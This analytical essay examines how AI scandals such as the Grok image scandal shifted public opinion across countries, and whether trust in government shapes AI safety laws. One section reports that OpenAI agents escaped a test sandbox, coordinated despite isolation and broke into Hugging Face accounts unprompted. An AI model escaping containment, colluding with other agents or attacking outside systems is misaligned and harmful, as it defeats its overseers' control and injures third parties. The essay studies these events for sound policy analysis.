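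A figure of 96% is almost useless for comparing countries because no country could score much higher. Questions about penalties leave more room for disagreement. Euronews (2026) describes a YouGov poll that asked Europeans what should happen if X failed to respond adequately to a fine from the European Commission. Seventy percent wanted further consequences, and roughly half of all respondents wanted a ban, either alone or combined with more fines.

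The fine dated from December 2025 and was for other matters, such as X's misleading "verified" badges. People polled in February had probably heard about Grok, but they may also have disliked X or Musk for years. The poll measures hostility to the company at least as much as a reaction to an AI failure.

About half of the Europeans surveyed were open to banning X altogether, but their governments left even Grok available. Indonesia's government blocked Grok, but there is little evidence of how many Indonesians wanted it to. A study that measured public reaction by government action would therefore get the comparison badly wrong.

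### Excitement about AI before and after

Ipsos' yearly survey allows a comparison of attitudes. It interviewed people between 21 March and 4 April 2025, before even the first reports about Grok's bikini images, and again in March 2026, about two months after the scandal. Six countries show the range of what happened:

| % excited about AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
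| Indonesia | 75 | 76 | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Malaysia | 74 | 68 | 77 | 71 | −6 |
| South Korea | 76 | 73 | 69 | 74 | +5 |
| South Africa | 59 | 61 | 61 | 68 | +7 |
| Germany | 43 | 46 | 45 | 37 | −8 |
| Great Britain | 42 | 38 | 37 | 29 | −8 |

In the 2025 survey, the countries most excited about AI also tended to trust AI companies more, though excitement and trust are not the same. Across the six countries, the correlation between excitement in 2025 and the later change is +0.34, which is the direction the cushioning hypothesis predicts. Each extra 10 points of excitement in 2025 went with a change that was 1.3 points more favourable.

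Regression to the mean lowers the slope, so correcting for it makes this positive slope slightly steeper. The 2025 levels in these six countries have a variance of 302. A polling error of 3 points has a variance of 9, so *k*, the ratio of the two, is 9/302, or about 0.03. Blomqvist's formula then gives a corrected slope of (0.13 + 0.03)/(1 − 0.03), or about +0.16.

A correlation across six countries has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so +0.34 falls far short. The quiet-period check is a bigger problem. Between 2024 and 2025, before the Grok scandal, the slope for the same six countries was already +0.10, so nearly all of the apparent cushioning could be ordinary drift that happened to run the same way two years in a row. Across all 30 countries in the 2025 survey, the slope for 2024 to 2025 was only +0.01, which suggests that the +0.10 was due to which six countries happen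 to be in the table.

Much of the apparent reaction in Indonesia and Malaysia, the two countries that blocked Grok first, is probably regression to the mean. Malaysia's 6-point fall followed a 9-point rise the year before, and Indonesia returned to its 2024 level. Compared with their averages for 2023 to 2025, Indonesia was down 1 point in 2026 and Malaysia was down 2.

Britain and Germany, by contrast, were 10 and nearly 8 points below their three-year averages. With the averages as the baseline, the correlation across the six countries rises to 0.62, which is still not significant. The standard deviation of the changes across the 30 countries from 2024 to 2025 was about 3.8 points, so a fall of 8 points is about twice the typical change. But with 30 countries, one or two changes that large should occur in most years without any scandal. Argentina, for example, fell by 9 points between 2024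 and 2025.

Other British answers make it doubtful that the Grok scandal caused the drop in enthusiasm. Britons' trust that AI companies will protect personal data rose from 33% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, though a scandal about a company's chatbot abusing people's photos should have lowered it. Nervousness about AI hardly changed; it was 61% in 2025 and, according to Ipsos, 62% in 2026. Britons seem to have become less enthusiastic about AI without becoming more afraid of it or less trusting of the companies, which looks more like boredom or disillusionment than outrage at a scandal.

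Much else happened in the twelve months between the two surveys. In August 2025, a widely shared deepfake video appeared to show Indonesia's finance minister calling teachers a burden on the state, and looters ransacked her home later that month during violent protests. Indonesians who became less excited about AI might have been thinking of that video. South Korean chipmakers were earning record profits from AI. Ipsos found in 2025 that the countries most excited about AI were usually those that expected it to help their economies, so the chip boom could well explain why excitement rose in South Korea while Grok was in the news.

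An annual survey can't separate these causes. Weekly polls in January 2026 could have, because most of the other events didn't fall in the same fortnight. Failing that, pollsters could have asked people whether they had heard about the Grok images and compared those who had with those who hadn't, although people who follow the news also differ in other ways.

Pew Research Center also ran surveys before and after the scandal, in 2025 and 2026, which allow a second comparison. The 2025 survey didn't include Malaysia, but it covered Indonesia through face-to-face interviews. If Indonesian concern about AI rose between the two surveys, that would be stronger evidence than a 4-point fall among members of an online panel.

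### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face (SC Media UK, *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*). Outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI found that roughly 700 agents had cooperated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026). The agents reached four accounts, and security researchers thought the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and possible to stop (Constantin, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

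The best-known official response was the lawsuit that the state of California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". In January, California's attorney general had announced an investigation of xAI within two weeks of the Grok images becoming a scandal. Preparing a lawsuit takes much longer than announcing an investigation, so the four-month gap before the OpenAI suit doesn't show that officials cared less.

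Most Americans polled in the following months were worried about AI. In September, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

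These figures describe opinion after the break-in, but showing that it changed would take an earlier poll with the same questions. Americans were already uneasy in June, when 52% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans were the most likely of 32 populations to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

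Comparing different polls can easily suggest a public reaction that didn't happen. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) surveyed 1,133 Americans in January and found that 26% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Ipsos found that only 10% of Americans considered its effect positive. The 16-point difference could be mistaken for a collapse in optimism, but most people in the Ipsos survey said the effect was mixed, and many of them might have chosen "somewhat positive" in YouGov's survey.

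Even a perfect pair of American polls would be hard to interpret, because the autumn of 2026 was the end of a midterm election campaign and politicians of both parties had reasons to talk about jobs and data centres. Americans are also among the publics that trust AI least, so their reaction is weak evidence of how Indonesians or South Koreans responded to the same news.

### What the next international surveys could show

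Two international surveys were completed before the break-in and can serve as a baseline for it. Ipsos questioned people in 32 countries in March 2026, and Pew finished its 37-country survey in June, just before the incident. Both came after the Grok scandal, so the baseline includes any lasting effect the scandal had. As of early December 2026, neither organisation had published a later international survey. Both usually interview people in the first half of the year, so the first comparable figures will probably come from spring 2027.

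Such a wave could detect a fairly modest effect. The standard error of the slope is roughly

standard deviation of the changes / (standard deviation of the baseline × √(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of countries. In the 2025 Ipsos data, the baseline levels of excitement had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, and the changes from the year before had one of 3.8. With 30 countries, that gives 3.8/(14.5 × 5.4), or about 0.05. A slope would have to be steeper than about 0.10 in either direction to be significant, and a survey would detect a true slope of 0.14 about four times in five. For one country at 80% and another at 30%, a slope of 0.14 means a difference of 7 points in how far they fall. If trust matters as much as that, the 2027 surveys should be able to find it.

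The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the changes would vary no more than they did between 2024 and 2025. A real shock would probably affect countries unequally for many reasons besides trust. The calculation also can't remove the effects of other events between the surveys, a problem that also spoils the Grok comparison.

Hardly anyone outside the technology industry was personally affected by the break-in, so a country's exposure depended almost entirely on how much its news media covered the story. Researchers could count the articles and broadcasts about it in each country during July and August and use that count as the exposure term, whereas for a reactor meltdown they could use distance as a rough measure of danger. Coverage may have been heavier in France than in its neighbours, for example, because Hugging Face's founders are French.

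A better survey would also ask people whether they had heard of the incident. By spring 2027 the share who say yes could be low in many places, because many people may have forgotten a nine-month-old news story about software.

### Victims, understanding and blame

| | Grok images | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Women and children in the altered photos | Hugging Face and the holders of four accounts |
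| What people had to understand | A single picture | What AI agents are and why OpenAI had isolated them |
| Who could be blamed | xAI, X and the users who asked for the images | OpenAI, and perhaps weak defences |
| Main early response | Action by governments on several continents within two weeks | A lawsuit by California after four months |

The victims of the Grok images were identifiable people. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her, three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June. Any woman who had posted a photo of herself could imagine the same happening to her. The Hugging Face break-in was harder to relate to, because few people can imagine having an account there.

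The images were also much easier to understand than the break-in. A politician could condemn them without knowing how Grok works. To see why the break-in was alarming, people have to know that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Otherwise it sounds like another hack in which little was stolen and no one was hurt. It may have worried specialists far more than the general public, and a poll of all adults would mostly record the views of people who had heard a sentence or two about it.

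Whom people blame may matter most for their trust in AI itself. A person typed the request for each of the Grok images, and Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He had also joked about the craze on 2 January, posting that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. People could be furious with the users, and with a company whose owner seemed not to care, and still keep using other chatbots, much as Chinese drivers kept buying cars with driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash. That would fit the British figures, in which trust in AI companies in general didn't fall.

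No user asked for the Hugging Face break-in. California has accused OpenAI of carelessness, but the agents' own behaviour was a large part of what went wrong, and other companies build agents too. People who understood this would have less reason to think that switching to a competitor solves the problem. The break-in could therefore damage trust in AI as a technology more than the Grok images did, even though it caused much less anger. If so, the effect should appear first among people who follow AI closely, and in answers to questions about whether anyone can control AI rather than questions about excitement.

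## Whether trust decides what safety rules a country can impose

People who doubt that anyone can control AI may still want their government to try. Whether safety rules take effect depends on how many people want them, whether the government has the power to pass them, and whether companies and users comply. Distrust of AI companies gives people a reason to want rules, but distrust of the government may make costly rules harder to pass and easier to ignore.

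So far, trust in government is a poor guide to a country's AI laws. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI more than any other public did, yet Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidelines. South Koreans trusted their government less than average, and South Korea has a binding AI law. Americans trusted theirs the least, and US states have passed AI laws that the federal government is trying to override.

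### Why people may want rules from officials they distrust

Countries where people distrust one another tend to regulate business more heavily. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries. It measured distrust by the share of people who say you need to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation (a correlation of about 0.57). Among countries with similar incomes, education and populations, 10 percentage points more distrust went with about 15% more steps.

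This is puzzling, because people in distrustful countries often distrust officials too and have little reason to give them more power. Aghion and colleagues explain it with a model in which everyone knows that some officials are corrupt.

In the model, families first decide whether to raise their children to be honest. Each child later learns how much they could produce as an entrepreneur, an amount between 0 and 1. Honest entrepreneurs harm nobody, but dishonest ones pollute or sell dangerous goods, and the harm each does to society exceeds the value of anything they could produce.

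People then vote on whether entrepreneurs should need a permit. The officials who issue permits come from the same population, so they are as honest or dishonest as everyone else. Officials can't tell which entrepreneurs are dangerous, so honest ones refuse everyone, while dishonest ones sell permits for a bribe. The most profitable bribe is 0.5, so permits go only to dishonest entrepreneurs who can produce more than 0.5 and who meet a dishonest official.

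Let *u* be the share of dishonest people and *e* the harm that each dishonest entrepreneur does. Leaving out a tiny bonus for honesty, the average benefit to society is

without permits: 0.5 − *u* × *e*

with permits: (*u*² / 2) × (0.75 − *e*)

The 0.5 is what the average entrepreneur produces. The *u* is squared because a harmful business opens only if both the entrepreneur and the official are dishonest. If *e* is 2, for instance, the results are:

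| Share of dishonest people | Without permits | With permits from partly corrupt officials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

Permits become worthwhile once more than about 27% of people are dishonest. In the bottom row, every official takes bribes, but society is still better off with permits because the bribe keeps out entrepreneurs who would produce little and do as much harm as the others. People in that society would want even stricter control, since a complete ban on private business would raise the result to zero.

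A society can get stuck with permits or without them. Families gain nothing by raising dishonest children if there are no permits. But when permits are required, a dishonest child can buy one and can collect bribes as an official, so dishonesty pays and the demand for regulation continues.

Opinion surveys support the idea that distrust increases demand for regulation. In the 1990s, about 92% of Russians and 78% of Spaniards wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with fewer than half of people in English-speaking and Nordic countries. Across countries, distrust of other people accounted for a third of the variation in support for wage controls.

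The evidence has limits. The link between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries, partly because several formerly socialist ones had high distrust and little regulation. The number of steps needed to open a shop is also a poor guide to safety rules for a dangerous technology. And the model assumes that officials know nothing about the businesses they license, whereas AI regulators can test a system, at least to some extent, before deciding whether to allow it.

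Rules may also change how much people trust each other and the state. Aghion and colleagues studied what happened in formerly socialist countries after their governments gave up most of their control over the economy. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 points more there than in Western countries, and more people came to think that taking a bribe could be justified. Distrust of other people didn't rise significantly more. If regulation can affect trust, a country's trust in its AI regulators may partly reflect the rules it already has. The European Union (EU) and South Korea, for example, passed their AI laws before Ipsos' 2025 survey.

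### Why distrust can weaken support for costly rules

Another line of research suggests that people who distrust the government want it to do less. Hetherington (2005) argued in *Why Trust Matters* that American policy had moved to the right since the 1960s, although the public had not become more conservative, because Americans had lost faith in the federal government, which would have had to run most progressive programmes. As trust fell, so did support for welfare and food stamps. Trust rose temporarily after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when people were thinking mainly about security.

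According to this theory, trust matters most when the government asks people for a sacrifice, such as paying for a programme that mainly benefits others. Taxes on fossil fuels are a good test because everyone who drives or heats a home pays them, while the benefit is distant and uncertain. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes a study of 23 European countries, in which three quarters of people believed in climate change and its dangers but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Political trust varied much more between countries than beliefs about the climate. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2019) found that in countries with little political trust, such as Poland and Spain, even people who believed in climate change didn't support higher taxes.

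Distrust may reduce support for policies by making them look more expensive. Fairbrother and his co-workers later asked people in four European countries about 16 climate policies, including taxes, bans, regulations and subsidies, and varied which version of each policy people saw. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) reports that people with low political trust were more likely to overestimate what the policies would cost, and that taxes met the most resistance. Economists often propose returning the money from a fuel tax by cutting other taxes, but people who distrust the government have little reason to believe it will make those cuts.

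Trust in government seems to give a government more freedom to do what it wants, including things its own supporters dislike, so it doesn't always lead to more government action. *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* found that American liberals who trusted the government were more willing than distrustful ones to support tax cuts, which liberals usually oppose. A trusted government could impose strict AI rules or repeal them.

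These studies mostly compare trusting people with distrustful ones at a single time, so they can't show what happens when trust falls. Devine tested this in *Political Trust and Redistribution Preferences*. In four British experiments between 2020 and 2022, with nearly 7,000 people in total, some participants read about an anonymous scientist's good or bad experience of working with the government, and others read about working in a bookshop. The stories about the government were meant to raise or lower trust, but they had practically no effect on support for government spending to reduce inequality, even when the question mentioned higher taxes. In a Swiss survey that followed about 12,600 people over 19 years, those whose trust changed didn't significantly change their views on redistribution.

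More trusting people were still more supportive of redistribution in general. Devine suggests that both attitudes may come from stable features of a person. If the same is true of AI rules, a scandal could lower trust in the government without reducing support for the rules. But living through a real scandal may affect people more than reading a story of about 150 words.

### Companies, officials and the people who pay

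The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they concern distrust of different people. In the surveys used by Aghion and colleagues, people who distrusted companies or strangers wanted the government to take more responsibility. People who distrusted civil servants were no more or less likely to want this. The differences were small, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but they fit the idea that demand for regulation comes mainly from fear of private businesses and other people.

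Distrust of government should weaken support for AI safety rules less than it weakens support for fuel taxes. Drivers notice a fuel tax every time they fill the tank, while the first costs of an AI safety rule fall on the company that has to test its systems and report accidents. That could change if companies persuade people that the rules will make AI more expensive or put them out of work, since distrustful people seem more willing to believe that a policy is costly.

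Both theories predict demand for national rules in Canada, where people trust their country to regulate AI much more than they trust AI companies. They differ on the United States, where people trust neither the companies nor the federal government very much. Aghion and colleagues would expect Americans to want rules anyway, while Hetherington would expect them to resist any that require a sacrifice.

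A failure could therefore have different political effects depending on whom people blame. If they blame a careless company, more of them will probably want the government to step in. If they blame the regulator that approved the product, they may still want rules but insist that someone else enforce them.

### Trust and AI law in 2026

Ipsos asked people in 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Across 30 countries, 54% did. In the ranking published by Stanford HAI, trust was lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%), Hungary (33%), Great Britain (39%) and Canada (40%), and highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). The table compares these answers with the main AI rules in late 2026.

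| | % who trust their government, 2025 | Main AI rules | Binding? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | State laws, including California's (in force since January 2026) and New York's (from January 2027) | Yes, in those states | California's attorney general; New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Japan | 32 | AI Promotion Act (2025) | A law, but without penalties | A cabinet body led by the prime minister, which can investigate and advise |
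| EU members | 33 (Hungary) to 61 (Poland) | AI Act (in stages since February 2025) | Yes | European Commission and national authorities |
| South Korea | 46 | AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Yes | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Singapore | 81 | Model AI Governance Framework (since 2019) | No | None |
| China | No comparable figure | Rules on algorithms (2022), generative AI (2023) and labels (2025) | Yes | Cyberspace Administration of China |

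The table shows no clear relation between trust and binding rules. Singapore has high trust, but its rules are not among the strictest, which counts against the idea that trust makes strict rules possible. Aghion's model predicts that distrust produces strict rules, yet Japan, where trust is low, has only a law without penalties.

The laws called "binding" also carry very different penalties. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for using a banned form of AI. The largest fine under South Korea's act is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A technology company might worry more about bad publicity than such a small fine. South Korea's law is therefore closer to Singapore's guidelines than it appears in the table.

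Public trust doesn't determine the law, as the ten EU members in the survey show most clearly. Poles are almost twice as likely as Hungarians to trust their government to regulate AI, yet both live under the same AI Act. National authorities may enforce the Act differently, however, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing them. Because these ten countries share one law, an analyst should count them as one case, which reduces the sample from 30 countries to 21 cases. A correlation then has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant.

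General political trust can't replace a survey question about AI, as Poland shows. Fairbrother and colleagues used Poland as an example of a country with little political trust, but it had the highest trust of the ten EU members in the Ipsos survey. Sweden, where political trust is usually high, was at 46%. Poland's government changed between the two studies, which could explain part of the difference.

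China is hard to place because Stanford HAI's chart of this question leaves it out. Ipsos found high trust in AI companies there, and Edelman, a public relations firm, has repeatedly found trust in government above 80% in its online surveys. Respondents may have answered guardedly, which would inflate both figures. If Chinese trust is above average, China combines high trust with binding rules, the opposite of Singapore's approach. Neither government has to win a close election, so neither needs high trust to pass a law.

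### How much the public wants rules

More Americans worry that their government will regulate AI too little than too much. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states, 41% said federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure, according to Stanford HAI. Supporters of the two parties gave similar answers, but 51% of people aged 65 and over expected too little regulation.

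Someone who answers this question by saying the government "won't go far enough" wants stricter rules and doubts that she will get them. Aghion and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which people want more from a government they have a low opinion of. But we can't tell from her answer whether she would still support the rules if she had to give something up for them.

Public demand doesn't explain which states acted first. California and New York were the first to pass safety laws for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. In New York, 36% of people worried about too little federal regulation and 31% about too much, one of the narrowest gaps in the country. The figures were 39% and 28% in California, compared with 48% and 20% in Missouri. California is home to most of the leading AI companies, which gives its legislators more influence over them and more reason to pay attention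 to AI. However, the survey asked about federal rules, and some people may want their state to act instead.

The link between trust and demand for regulation is just as weak internationally. A survey by Ipsos and Google asked people which mattered more, advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI or using regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. The share who chose regulation was 30% in South Korea, 33% in Japan, 44% in the United States, 47% in Singapore and 54% in India. Across the 19 countries that were also in Ipsos' 2025 survey, the correlation between this share and trust in the government to regulate AI is about 0.10.

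South Korea has a binding AI law even though its public was among the least interested in regulation, while Singapore, whose public was more interested, has voluntary guidelines. The survey question was about protecting industries, and one about preventing accidents might produce a different ranking. Still, these figures give little reason to think that governments simply pass the AI laws their publics ask for.

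### Why some governments acted and others didn't

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act during a political crisis. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. On 26 December, it passed the act almost unanimously. The main parties were fighting over almost everything else, but both wanted to promote the AI industry, and the act does this as well as setting safety duties.

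The crisis also makes the South Korean trust figure hard to interpret. Ipsos finished its interviews on 4 April 2025, the day the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The 46% may be unusually low, and it measures trust in a government that was about to be replaced.

Singapore's government could probably pass a binding law within weeks, because the same party has governed since 1959 with a large majority. It has done so for problems it considered urgent, such as deepfakes of election candidates, which it banned in 2024. For most other uses of AI it prefers guidelines, partly to attract companies and investment. High trust may help it rely on guidelines without much protest, just as trusting American liberals were more willing to accept tax cuts.

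The United States has many "veto points", the political science term for people or bodies that must agree before a law can pass. A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. These hurdles make it hard for Congress to pass AI safety rules or to stop the states from passing their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

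President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

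Governors could also block state laws. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A milder law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she found the original too vague and wanted it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

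Colorado never enforced its original law, which was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating against people. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, and companies have until January 2027 to comply with the new version (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Two months after the repeal, the Trump administration singled out the old law in a proposal against state AI rules (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In the 50-state survey, 43% of Coloradans had worried about too little federal regulation and 29% about too much, so public opposition to regulation probably doesn't explain the repeal.

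Companies have lobbied hard against some of these laws. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Lobbying can work even when most people want stricter rules, because few voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, while it may be a company's main political concern.

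The EU's experience is similar. Its AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed were also late. The amendment that introduced the nudification ban postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Europeans' fairly high trust in the EU as a regulator at the time didn't prevent the delay.

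Rivalry between countries gives governments another reason to avoid strict AI rules. American officials argue that such rules would help China overtake the United States, and Japan's government says it wants to make the country the most AI-friendly in the world. But China faces the same competition and has had binding rules for years. Its rules on chatbots mostly serve the government's interest in controlling information, so it can see them as worth a competitive disadvantage. Rivalry seems to influence which rules a government accepts more than whether it accepts any.

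### Who has to comply

A law that depends on millions of people's cooperation needs more trust than one that applies to a few companies. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov compared European regions at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. After governments told people to stay at home, non-essential trips fell more in regions where people already trusted politicians more. Police can't check every journey, so lockdowns relied heavily on people's willingness to follow the rules.

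Most safety rules for frontier AI don't work like this. New York's law covers only developers that train very large models, and a regulator can write to each of them. Their compliance depends on the size of the fines, the regulator's staff and how easily the regulator can discover violations, so a company may comply to avoid a heavy fine even if people don't trust the government.

Public trust matters more for rules about how people use AI, such as age limits for chatbots or a ban on making fake nude images at home. In July 2025, Britain began to require age checks on pornography websites. Apps that disguise a user's location, which can get around the checks, soon topped the download charts. Some of the people who downloaded them probably distrusted the companies asking for their identity documents, but others may have been under 18.

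Aghion's model gives another reason to expect weak compliance in distrustful countries. In the model, officials in these countries are as dishonest as everyone else, so the most harmful businesses bribe them to get around the rules. A distrustful country could therefore have more rules than a trusting one but less protection. Comparing the texts of AI laws, as in the table above, would not show this.

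### Does distrust change who makes the rules?

People who distrust one regulator can turn to another. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues asked how far people trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively:

| % who trust it to regulate AI (and % who don't) | Median of 25 countries | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 (34) | 43 (40) |
| United States | 37 (48) | 44 (47) |
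| China | 27 (60) | 13 (76) |

Americans trust the EU about as much as their own country. Republicans trust the United States more than Democrats do, so some Democrats may see European rules as a substitute for rules they don't expect from Washington. That could help the EU's rules spread, because a company that has already changed its product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version elsewhere.

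Americans don't trust the federal government to regulate AI, and their state legislatures have done so instead. The difficulty of passing anything through Congress is a simpler explanation for this than distrust moving the demand for rules from one government to another, and it would apply even if Americans trusted the federal government completely. Distrust of a Republican president can't have been why Colorado passed its original law and California its vetoed bill, because both passed in 2024, when Democrats governed both states and held the White House.

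Members of Congress have since tried to set AI rules nationally. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, two House members who had worked on AI legislation, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, backed a bill called the FRONTIER Act. It would replace differing state rules with national standards, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Overriding state laws could therefore strengthen or weaken safety rules, depending on what replaces those laws.

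People who distrust their own government don't always trust a higher authority such as the EU instead. Only about four in ten Greeks and Italians trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with around seven in ten Germans and Dutch people. Within Germany, 43% of supporters of the far-right party AfD trust the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other people. Someone who distrusts politicians in general may find no regulator acceptable. If such people become a majority, their distrust could block rules altogether, whichever body proposed them.

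Britain's creation of a separate food agency after the mad cow scandal suggests that this needn't happen even after a serious loss of trust.
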